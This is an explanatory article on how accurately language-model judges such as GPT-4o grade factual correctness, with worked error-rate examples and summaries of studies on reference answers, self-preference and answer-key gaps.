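# How reliable language-model judges such as GPT-4o are at grading factual accuracy, and how to check their error rates

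## What a language-model judge does and the two ways it can be wrong

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that is instructed to decide whether a piece of machine-written text is correct. Its decision on each item, usually "correct" or "incorrect", is called the verdict. Researchers use judges to score other models' answers to test questions, hospitals and companies use them to check machine-written documents, and developers use them to choose machine-written examples for training the next model. In each case the judge stands in for a person who knows the subject. Checking how well it does this requires having qualified people label a sample of the same items and counting the items where their labels and the verdicts differ.

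### From human graders and word counts to judges

Before 2023, researchers usually checked whether a free-form answer was right by paying people to read it or by computing a word-overlap score. Human work of this kind is slow. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), finance professionals wrote a test of 160 questions. Each question and its answer took about an hour to create and verify, not counting the time to grade models on them.

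Word-overlap scores take almost no computing power. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, which a person has written or verified. Because these scores measure wording, they barely separate "the drug lowers blood pressure" from "the drug never lowers blood pressure", and they can give a low score to a correct answer that is phrased unexpectedly. Krumdick and colleagues tested them on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, by picking the answer that overlapped more with the expert's reference as the right one. On Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, BLEU reached 0.15, ROUGE 0.26 and a related score called METEOR 0.28.

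Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced the modern language-model judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They had OpenAI's GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers, and its choices matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. The humans chose the answer they preferred, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would catch a false statement.

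Language-model judges have become common in research on text generation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on the subject from four conferences. Under 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a judge, compared with 46% of those from 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, and word-overlap scores remained in use. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly compared a judge with human evaluation.

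### One grading call

A grading call is a single request to the judge model. Krumdick and colleagues published their full prompts, and one of their finance questions shows what a call contains.

The prompt begins with instructions to act as an impartial judge of correctness, treat the reference answer as always right, and compare the answers and list any mistakes before ruling. It then gives the question, in which a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 on each of two later dates, and must show the effect in its 2023 accounts. In the reference answer, an expert spreads the $21,000 evenly over two years and takes nine months' worth, which gives an expense of $7,875, of which $4,875 is still unpaid. The prompt ends with the answer to be graded, which comes from another model. Suppose that answer gives the expense as $3,000, the cash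 the business paid in 2023.

The judge then writes its reasoning, which should mention that the answer has confused cash with expense, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect" in a fixed format. A script extracts that last word and discards the rest. This step can fail when a judge doesn't follow the format, and Krumdick and colleagues dropped one small model as a judge for that reason.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much reasoning first or having a reference answer helps GPT-4 grade maths. They showed it two answers to each of ten questions, in both orders, for 20 judgments in all. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20. This fell to 6 when the prompt asked for reasoning first, and to 3 when it included a reference answer. Some of the failures were on problems that GPT-4 could solve when given only the question, but the wrong answer in the prompt had misled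 it.

Twenty judgments is a very small sample, and current models reason before they answer whether or not they are prompted to. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) lowered the reasoning effort of ten such judges from medium to low and found no effect on accuracy. All ten had a reference answer, so the result may not apply to judges without one.

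A language model can return different verdicts on the same prompt because it picks its words partly at random. Krumdick and colleagues therefore ran every call five times and took the majority verdict. If a judge erred on 20% of runs and the runs were independent, a majority of five would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But runs of one model are rarely independent. A judge that lacks a fact will tend to miss the error on all five runs, so the majority verdict will be wrong even though the runs agree. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found that two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their own verdicts on a second run but strongly favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt.

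### What the judge has to compare with

How hard the task is depends on what else the prompt contains. If it includes a reference answer, the judge has to decide whether two texts agree. Telling $3,000 from $7,875 requires no accounting knowledge, but the judge must still recognise the same fact in different words.

Grading is a longer job when the judge works from a source document, such as the transcript of a medical consultation, a patient's record or a treatment guideline, because it has to check every statement in the text against that document. If omissions count as errors, it must also notice what is missing. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes one design that breaks a text into single claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or not found in excerpts from the patient's record. Only 6 of the 134 studies had the judge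 look up outside evidence of this kind.

A judge given neither a reference answer nor a source has only its own knowledge to grade from. Some designs have the judge write its own answer first and then grade against that. One of the judges tested in *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of answer pairs for testing judges, works this way. The judge's answer then serves as a reference that nobody has verified. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues. They found 15 wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

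A judge can grade answers one at a time (single grading), which gives an accuracy rate, or choose the better of two (pairwise grading). The answer it chooses may still be false, since both may be wrong. The order of the answers can also affect the choice. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, it kept the same choice in only 65% of cases. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and count a changed choice as a tie. If a test guarantees one right and one wrong answer per pair, random guessing would score about 50%, so that is the baseline for pairwise accuracy.

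### Two kinds of error

A judge that grades single answers can reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two rates to measure these errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, so one minus sensitivity is the false-rejection rate. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejects. Whether an answer counts as correct depends on the human label, which is a qualified person's decision on the same item.

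Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 grades 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct (a true accuracy of 80%).

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: correct | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Human label: incorrect | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The judge accepts 840 answers, for a raw score of 84%. Most evaluations publish the raw score, which here is four points too high. The judge makes 120 mistakes, but the 40 correct answers it rejects offset half of the 80 incorrect answers it accepts. With other error rates, or a different share of correct answers, the raw score can also be too low. Someone who knows both error rates can calculate the true accuracy from the raw score.

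The table also shows how likely a single verdict is to be right. About 90% of the 840 accepted answers are correct. Of the 160 rejected answers, 40 are correct, so a quarter of the rejections are mistakes, even though the judge rejects only 5% of correct answers.

Agreement with the human labels is (760 + 120) / 1,000, or 88%. That is only 8 percentage points higher than a judge would get by accepting every answer without checking it, since it would agree with the humans on all 800 correct answers. Such a judge would also give any set of answers a raw score of 100%.

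Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge in the example accepts 84% of the answers and the humans accept 80%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept an answer 0.84 × 0.80 = 67.2% of the time and both would reject it 0.16 × 0.20 = 3.2% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 70.4%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. For the judge that accepts everything, chance agreement is 80%, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

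A simpler measure, Youden's J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The judge in the example has a J of 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55, and the judge that accepts everything has a J of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If two models differ by ten points in true accuracy, a judge with a J of 0.55 and the same error rates on both will score them 5.5 points apart on average, according to an equation that Lee and colleagues derive for the expected raw score. With a J of 0, the average difference in scores will be zero, however large the true difference is.

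Unlike J, kappa changes with the proportion of correct answers in the set. If the same judge grades a set in which 95% of the answers are correct, agreement rises to about 93% and kappa falls to about 0.44, while J stays at 0.55.

Current judges differ a good deal in which of the two errors they make. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten judges grade 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with a verified answer in the prompt. Across all versions of the prompt and settings, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst combination was right 92.7% of the time. These figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy somewhat, because wherever at least 90% of the combinations agreed, the researchers counted the majority verdict as correct, and would therefore miss an error shared by nearly all of them.

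Although their totals were similar, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash made opposite kinds of mistakes. On 124 items where the judges were nearly unanimous, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting right answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by accepting wrong ones. The answers came from another Gemini model, so part of the explanation may be self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output or that of related models. The prompt also affected which kind of mistake was more common. Wrong acceptances made up 81% of all mistakes with a minimal prompt and 52% with long, detailed instructions, while overall accuracy barely changed.

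Studies differ in which result they call "positive". Lee and colleagues use the term for an accepted answer, and Krumdick and colleagues and Vaugrante and Hagendorff likewise use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the judge accepted. Studies of error detection often count a found error as the positive instead. Under that convention, the judge in the example has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and the 80 wrong answers it accepted are false negatives. Agreement, kappa and J are the same under both conventions, but the F1 score changes. F1 combines the share of positives found with the share of positive calls that are right. In the example, it is 0.93 if acceptance is the positive and 0.67 if a found error is. A reader has to know which convention a study follows before comparing its numbers with another's.

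### GPT-4o as the default grader

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), it matched the earlier GPT-4 Turbo on English text at half the price and twice the speed, and developers could send it five times as many requests. Price, speed and request limits matter for grading because it involves sending thousands of near-identical requests. Zheng and colleagues had also already made GPT-4 a respectable choice of judge. Li and colleagues found GPT-4o in 34 of the 134 healthcare studies they reviewed, more than any other judge. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, a smaller review from 2026, counted GPT-family judges in 36 of 49 studies, 27 of which used no other family as judge.

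Price can be a good reason to choose a judge if someone checks its verdicts first. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, compared three judges with human experts. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 both reached a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, who reached 0.59 with each other. *PRBench* used o4-mini because it cost less.

By 2026 GPT-4o was far behind the best newer models at judging correctness, but only slightly behind at matching human preferences. Norman and colleagues compared it with newer models in March and April of that year. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with people 83% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which of two answers is objectively correct, GPT-4o scored 67% (kappa 0.31) and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% (kappa 0.84). The open-weight model gpt-oss 120B scored 85%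 on the same pairs, at about one-seventeenth of GPT-4o's list price for input.

The judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested in their October 2026 study are fairly representative of those now in use: GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash from Google, and open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February (OpenAI, 2026) and, according to its list of model retirements, will remove the remaining GPT-4o text models from its API on 14 January 2027, with gpt-6-luna as the suggested replacement. After that date, most researchers will be unable to have GPT-4o grade new items, so they will have to estimate its error rates on the datasets it graded from the verdicts it has already given.

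## Finance questions: GPT-4o as judge with and without a correct answer to compare with

To identify a wrong answer, a judge needs information about the right one, which can come from its prompt or its training. *No Free Labels*, by Krumdick and colleagues at the AI company Kensho, measures how much worse a judge does without a correct answer in its prompt.

### The questions, the answers and the labels

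Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions, arranged as 80 two-question conversations, with a reference answer for each question. The researchers call this set BFF-Bench (Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark). Many of the questions need a calculation, and each is meant to have one unambiguous answer. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting the 15 faulty reference answers they found.

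Six models, all released in 2024, answered the 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three people labelled each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". They could see the reference answer, and they marked an answer incorrect if any step was wrong. All three gave the same definite label to 54% of the answers, and two of the three did so for another 32%. The remaining 14% had no majority or a majority of "not sure", and the researchers set them aside as ambiguous. Excluding these answers probably makes the judges look more accurate, since an answer that divides three experts is likely to be hard for a model too. The researchers published the labels for all 1,200 answers as a dataset called VERDICTS, and tested the judges on the 1,036 answers that weren't ambiguous.

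The labels also show which questions each model could answer itself. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right and 75% of the MT-Bench ones. The other five models got between 35% and 52% of the finance questions right.

Five of the six models then served as judges, grading both single answers and pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Each judge graded with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human reference. Further runs used either a human reference edited to be wrong or a reference taken at random from another question.

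### GPT-4o's agreement with the experts

The table gives Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o's verdicts and the human labels, with margins of error that the researchers estimated by resampling the data.

| | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, questions GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Pairs, questions it got wrong | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.06 |
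| Single answers, questions it answered correctly | 0.46 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.06 | 0.59 ± 0.06 |
| Single answers, questions it got wrong | 0.16 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.81 ± 0.13 |

When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers without a reference, it judged fairly well on questions it could answer itself and poorly on the rest. Using its own answer as a reference improved its judgments when that answer was right and worsened them when it was wrong. A human reference removed most of the gap between the two groups of questions.

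The single-answer figures show the same pattern but are less precise, because GPT-4o got only about 60 of the 200 questions wrong. On those questions, its agreement without a correct reference was close to chance. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the kappa with a human reference on the same questions fell from 0.81 to 0.67 ± 0.21. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but a human reference did help under both prompts, since the bottom of the range with one is well above the top of the range without one.

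Even on questions it could answer, GPT-4o reached only 0.46 when grading single answers without a reference. The strict marking may partly explain this, since a judge that can produce the correct final figure can still miss a faulty step leading to it.

GPT-4o's overall kappa on single answers without a reference was 0.47, which is higher than the figure for either group of questions. This can happen because pooling the groups changes the mix of right and wrong answers. The overall figure hides the fact that the judge did little better than guessing on almost a third of the questions.

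The other four judges also did worse on questions they couldn't answer. On pairs from questions it had got wrong, Phi-4 scored −0.08 without a reference, which is no better than chance, and 0.75 with a human reference. A correct reference also helped more than a bigger model did. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 on single answers with human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.47 without them.

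The human-reference figures are probably a little too high, because the people who labelled the answers used the same references as the judge and were told to treat them as correct. If a reference contained a mistake, the judge and the labellers would tend to agree on the wrong verdict. This can't explain why judges without a reference did so much worse on some questions than on others.

### Grading from the judge's own belief

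The most likely explanation is that a judge without a reference works out its own answer and compares the response with it. In the telephone-lease question described earlier, a judge that confuses cash with expense would accept the wrong answer of $3,000 and reject the correct answer of $7,875.

The results for self-written references fit this account. A self-written reference makes the judge's own answer explicit in the prompt, which should help if that answer is right and hurt if it is wrong, as happened with GPT-4o on pairs.

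If this account is right, judges will also pass more of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers, because a model that made a mistake when answering will often make it again when grading. Krumdick and colleagues found this on average with every type of reference, and the difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or one it had written itself. They treat the difference as self-preference, but repeated mistakes would have the same effect even if the judge had no bias towards its own wording. Human references reduced the difference and lowered both error rates.

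This matters most for difficult tests. Developers write hard questions to tell strong models apart, and a judge is least likely to answer those questions correctly itself.

### When the reference is wrong

The researchers compared kinds of reference on the questions that people had confirmed GPT-4o answered correctly, combining the results of all five judges. Kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong reference.

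A wrong reference can therefore be worse than no reference. This is partly because the prompt describes the reference as always correct. A judge that followed the prompt would reject nearly every answer, right or wrong, and its kappa would be about 0. The harm was limited to questions the judge could answer itself, where kappa fell from 0.56 without a reference to 0.22 with a wrong one. On questions it couldn't answer, kappa was 0.22 without a reference and 0.24 with a wrong one.

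The margins of error for human references and verified GPT-4o references overlap, which suggests that a correct reference helps the judge about as much whether a person or GPT-4o wrote it. If so, experts could save time by checking model-written answers instead of writing their own. But this comparison includes only questions that GPT-4o got right, so someone still has to supply correct answers for the others. A judge that uses its own answers as references may also favour its own output more strongly, even if a person has checked those answers.

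Judges sometimes accepted a correct answer that contradicted an incorrect reference. Most of these cases were mistakes, such as stating that two texts agreed when they didn't. Only GPT-4o, of the five judges, sometimes rejected the reference. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o identified the error and accepted the answer with the correct definitions.

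Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how often judges do this. They took short factual questions from four public datasets, replaced each correct reference with a false one, and asked 13 judges to grade two answers, one that matched the original reference and one that matched the false one. The judges were supposed to grade by whatever reference they were given, so accuracy here measures how often they did that, not whether the answers they accepted were true.

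GPT-4o often failed to follow the false reference. On science questions, its accuracy fell from 99% to 77% when the false reference was plausible, and from 98% to 50% when it was a random answer of the same type. The judges' most common failure was rejecting an answer that plainly matched the reference in the prompt. The drop almost disappeared when the judge itself believed the false reference, so the judges could follow the instructions and failed mainly when the reference contradicted their beliefs. Rewording GPT-4o's prompt didn't solve the problem. Asking it to reason step by step made the drop smaller for plausible false references but larger for random ones on science questions.

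GPT-5's accuracy, by contrast, did not fall by more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models could make the problem worse, because GPT-5.2 had the steepest decline of the models the paper covers when a text conflicted with the model's own knowledge. That is indirect evidence about grading, whereas Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge.

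Following the reference answers closely helps a judge when they are right, but it carries their errors into the scores when they are wrong. GPT-4o's tendency to grade against the references would have caught some of those errors. If GPT-5 is typical of newer judges in following references closely, checking the references has become more important.

### Whether stronger judges escape the limit

Krumdick and colleagues tested only judges from 2024, and a stronger model can answer more questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores much higher than GPT-4o on JudgeBench, which shows that a more capable judge does better when it can work out the answer from the question.

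Using a stronger judge helps much less when the deciding facts are in a document the judge hasn't seen. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared three judges of different strength and price: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge graded the same items twice under the same instructions, once with the source document and once without.

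One example is a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost couldn't be determined from them. The judge found nothing wrong with this reply in three separate runs without the passages, but flagged it when given them, because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

The main comparison used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people had marked whether a document supports a claim. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which 0.5 is chance. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Without the document, the most expensive model did almost no better than the cheapest.

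Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, is 0.17 for the best judge without the document and 0.55 for the worst judge with it. A true difference of ten points between two systems would appear as 1.7 points with the first judge and 5.5 points with the second.

The human labels record whether a particular document supports the claim, so a true claim counts as unsupported if the document doesn't mention it. A judge that sees only the claim can't check this, however much it knows. Its low score was therefore to be expected, and doesn't show that strong judges are nearly useless without a reference. The study also covers only three models, and the researchers describe the flat scores as a plateau over a narrow range of judges, not as a ceiling.

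Together with the JudgeBench results, the study separates two reasons why a judge may not know the answer. It may be unable to solve the problem, or it may lack the necessary information. A better model may be able to solve a leasing problem that GPT-4o got wrong. But no model can know from training what a patient said in yesterday's consultation, so it can only guess whether a note about it is accurate.

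Giving the judge the source does not always help either. On summaries of long documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700 when it was given the document. On translations from English, having the source text made it miss more errors.

### A correct answer is not always the right thing to show

Unlike a BFF-Bench question, which has one right answer, a news article has many acceptable summaries. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for false sentences in 310 news summaries, varying whether it was given the article and whether it was given a correct summary written by a person.

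| The judge also saw | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.565 | 80% |
| The human summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the human summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge the human summary alone did not help, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. The researchers attribute this to the judge marking true sentences as unsupported when the human summary leaves out what they describe. It is less clear why the judge relied on the summary when it also had the article. The researchers suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they didn't test this. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same scores for the conditions with a human summary. However, the scoring used a small language model to match the errors the judge flagged to sentences, and no person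 checked the matches.

On questions with a single correct answer, the result was the opposite. Using pairs of correct and invented answers from the HaluEval dataset, the same judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the background text and 0.645 with only the question and the answer under review. The first score is high partly because the correct answers repeat the reference and are easy to match, but the judge also caught slightly more of the invented answers with the reference than with the background text. Krumdick and colleagues' advice to supply a verified reference therefore applies to questions with one right answer, while for summaries and similar documents the judge needs the source. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that even for questions, any gaps in the reference will carry over into the judge's grading.

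The HaluEval results also fit the idea that judges grade from their own beliefs. The judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the model to form its own answer and use that as a reference. This explanation is tentative because the two prompts also differed in wording.

### Acting on the verdicts, adding judges and allowing "don't know"

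A judge that lacks the necessary material can make a system's output worse if the system acts on its feedback. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues had two small models write responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, and then revise them after feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program counted how many requirements the responses met. The share was 84% before revision, 70% after feedback from a judge that was given only the response, and 88% after feedback from one that was also given the instruction. When the models were told to revise without any feedback, the share was 87%.

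Hiding the whole instruction is an extreme case. A more realistic version showed the judge the user's request but hid the format and length requirements, as if they were in a separate system prompt. The share still fell by 8 points. The harm was smaller on factual questions, where accuracy dropped from 77% to 73% after feedback from a judge without the background text, and to 74% when the model was just told to revise.

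Adding more judges doesn't supply the missing facts either. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small judges true claims from a fact-checking dataset, along with false copies in which a number or name had been changed. Without a reference, all three judges accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, about 3 times as often for changed numbers and 18 times as often for changed names. With a trusted reference, the three judges never all accepted the same false claim. These references were known to be relevant and correct, so this is a best case.

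Krumdick and colleagues' prompts allowed only "correct" or "incorrect", so a judge had to give a verdict even when it could only guess. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested judges that could decline to decide, using 300 claims whose evidence had been replaced with evidence written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still ruled on 43 of the claims, and 27 of its verdicts matched the correct label. One with 27 billion parameters ruled on only 21 and was right on 17. The larger model did better mostly because it declined more often, which it couldn't do if the prompt demanded a verdict on every item.

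## Short factual answers graded against an answer key

Judges are most accurate when a question has one short answer and the prompt includes that answer. It comes from the answer key, the list of reference answers supplied with a set of questions. The judges' remaining mistakes are mostly strict errors, in which the judge rejects a right answer, rather than lenient errors, in which it accepts a wrong one. The strict error rate is one minus sensitivity, and the lenient error rate is one minus specificity.

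### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, the best-known test of this kind, which has 4,326 questions. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. The question writers kept the questions narrow to make grading easy. For example, they had to ask which city the Obamas met in, because "where" could mean Chicago or a law firm.

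A ChatGPT model compares each response with the key and returns one of three verdicts. A response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively. It is not attempted if it neither gives the whole reference answer nor contradicts it. For the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the key is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted.

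The third verdict, "not attempted", separates models that guess from models that decline to answer. GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong, and declined only 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and 36% wrong, and declined 35%. The test's main score, an F-score, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. The judge's choice between "incorrect" and "not attempted" therefore affects the score, even though neither counts as a right answer. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI makes that choice matter less by telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that they should guess.

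### How well these graders match people

Wei and colleagues say they did not formally study their grader. They read 300 graded responses, 100 for each of the three possible verdicts, and disagreed with the grader on two of the responses.

The researchers also had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader rejected 56 of the answers. The researchers read all 56 and found that 15 were right, so rejecting them was a strict error by the grader. Another 13 were the person's own mistakes. The other 28 were rejected because of faults in the questions or the key, such as a question with two right answers, so the researchers estimated that about 3% of the test is faulty.

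If the 944 accepted answers were all right, the grader rejected 15 of 959 right answers, a strict error rate of 1.6%. But more than a quarter of its rejections were mistakes, because the person answering was nearly always right and there were few wrong answers to reject. With GPT-4o, which got most of the questions wrong, about 1% of rejections would be mistakes at the same strict error rate. Checking a weak model's rejected answers can therefore make a grader look more reliable than it will be when it grades a strong model.

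Google researchers later cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, corrected parts of the answer key and rewrote the grading prompt (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025, *SimpleQA Verified*). To find weaknesses in the old prompt, they ran it ten times on each response at a high randomness setting and read the responses whose verdicts varied most. This method finds unstable verdicts but misses any mistake the grader makes all ten times. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the grader for their published scores and did not report how often its verdicts matched human labels.

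*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of 150 answers to questions with a single right answer (kappa 0.95). On 150 answers to questions that accepted any item from a list, it agreed on 99.3% (kappa 0.98). The conditions favoured agreement, because answers were limited to one sentence and the annotator followed the same guidelines as the judge. The results are good evidence that GPT-5 can apply an answer key much as a person would, but the comparison didn't test whether the key was complete.

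### Fire-safety law: a judge that was too strict

Judges do worse when the reference answer is an explanation instead of a name or a date. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), Chae, Yeom and colleagues collected 876 questions about fire-safety rules that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, and used the agency's replies as the answer key. GPT-4o, the judge, was instructed to return 1 if an answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and 0 otherwise, with no explanation.

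To check the judge, two of the researchers rated answers that GPT-4o had also written. They could consult the official replies and the relevant laws, and their ratings agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

| | Researchers: correct | Researchers: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

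The judge accepted 85% of the correct answers (its sensitivity, 61.2 / 72.0) and rejected 97% of the incorrect ones (its specificity, 27.1 / 28.0). It agreed with the researchers on 88.3% of the answers, for a kappa of about 0.74. Nearly all its errors were correct answers marked wrong, so few errors cancelled out, and its raw score was 62% when the true accuracy was 72%. Nearly all the answers it accepted were right, but so were 28% of those it rejected.

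This kind of strictness lowers the scores of accurate systems more than those of inaccurate ones. With the same error rates, a system that is right 90% of the time would score 77%, and one that is right 20% of the time would still score about 20%. This assumes the judge would make errors at the same rates on other systems' answers, which the study didn't check.

GPT-4o accepted only about 3% of its own wrong answers, even though self-preference should have made it lenient. Having the official answer in the prompt probably helped. A small bias toward its own answers is still possible, because the researchers didn't compare these grades with human ratings of another model's answers.

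In one published example, the judge rejected an answer that the researchers had accepted as correct. The question was whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp might fall under an exemption for places with outside airflow, and advised asking the local fire station. GPT-4o's answer listed all the exemptions in the technical standard, including that one. According to Chae and colleagues, such rejections mostly occurred when the official reply was short and the answer was more detailed. The judge also rejected some factually consistent answers because they were less specific than the reply.

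The prompt probably contributed to this by asking for a single verdict on whether the answer was both true and complete enough. If the researchers judged completeness less strictly than the prompt required, some of the 10.8% reflects a difference in standards rather than a failure to recognise a right answer.

The judge rarely accepted answers it should have rejected, and those it did accept were too general. In one case, the agency had told a military unit to ask the Ministry of National Defense when its building was approved for use. GPT-4o's answer named the fire service instead, and the judge accepted it.

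### Right answers that the key leaves out

A judge can also follow the key and still reject a right answer, because the key doesn't include it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* measured how often this happens by having people label whether each answer was true, regardless of the key. On 624 answers, a judge given only the key accepted 5 false answers and rejected 66 true ones, mostly where the key was incomplete.

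Some answer keys are out of date. One gives Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, so a judge rejected "Columbus", which is now correct. Others are too narrow. When asked where in Australia the character Dame Edna Everage comes from, a system answered "Melbourne", and the judge rejected this because the key listed only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne.

The researchers then tested several graders on 998 new answers to trivia questions, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for all the language-model judges. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the answer key. The researchers used the annotators' labels to estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in the dataset were right, and 4% of those marked right were wrong.

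| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the key | 82% | 1% |
| Response contains an answer from the key | 28% | 6% |
| Judge with the key, two-way verdict | 20% | 3% |
| Judge with the key, five-point scale | 16% | 7% |
| Judge with the key and retrieved facts (FactForm) | 8% | 7% |

For graders that give partial marks, the strict error is the average mark lost on right answers, and the lenient error is the average mark given to wrong ones. The two-way judge, which uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. These figures are close to GPT-4o's on fire-safety law, although GPT-4o is a much older model.

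FactForm, the researchers' own grader, adds a Wikipedia search. A model writes the queries from the question alone, and a second model call condenses the results into a short note. Because the search never uses the answer being graded, a wrong answer can't bias the search towards evidence that supports it. The judge uses the note to decide whether an answer is right only when the answer doesn't match the key, and in those cases the note usually determines the grade.

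Retrieved facts make the most difference where the key is wrong or incomplete. The researchers had 26 answers that the dataset marked wrong but their annotators found right. Judges that saw only the key gave these an average mark of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, and judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. The key had failed in all of these cases, so the gain on an ordinary set is smaller. Adding FactForm's notes to the other judges' prompts for the new answers lowered the average of the strict and lenient errors by just under two percentage points.

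Retrieval also has drawbacks. FactForm cost about four times as much per answer as a judge with only the key, and a loosely worded note could cause grading errors. One note described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale, so FactForm accepted "9" where the annotators accepted only 8. The two-way judge with only the key was also more accurate than FactForm on answers marked right in the dataset.

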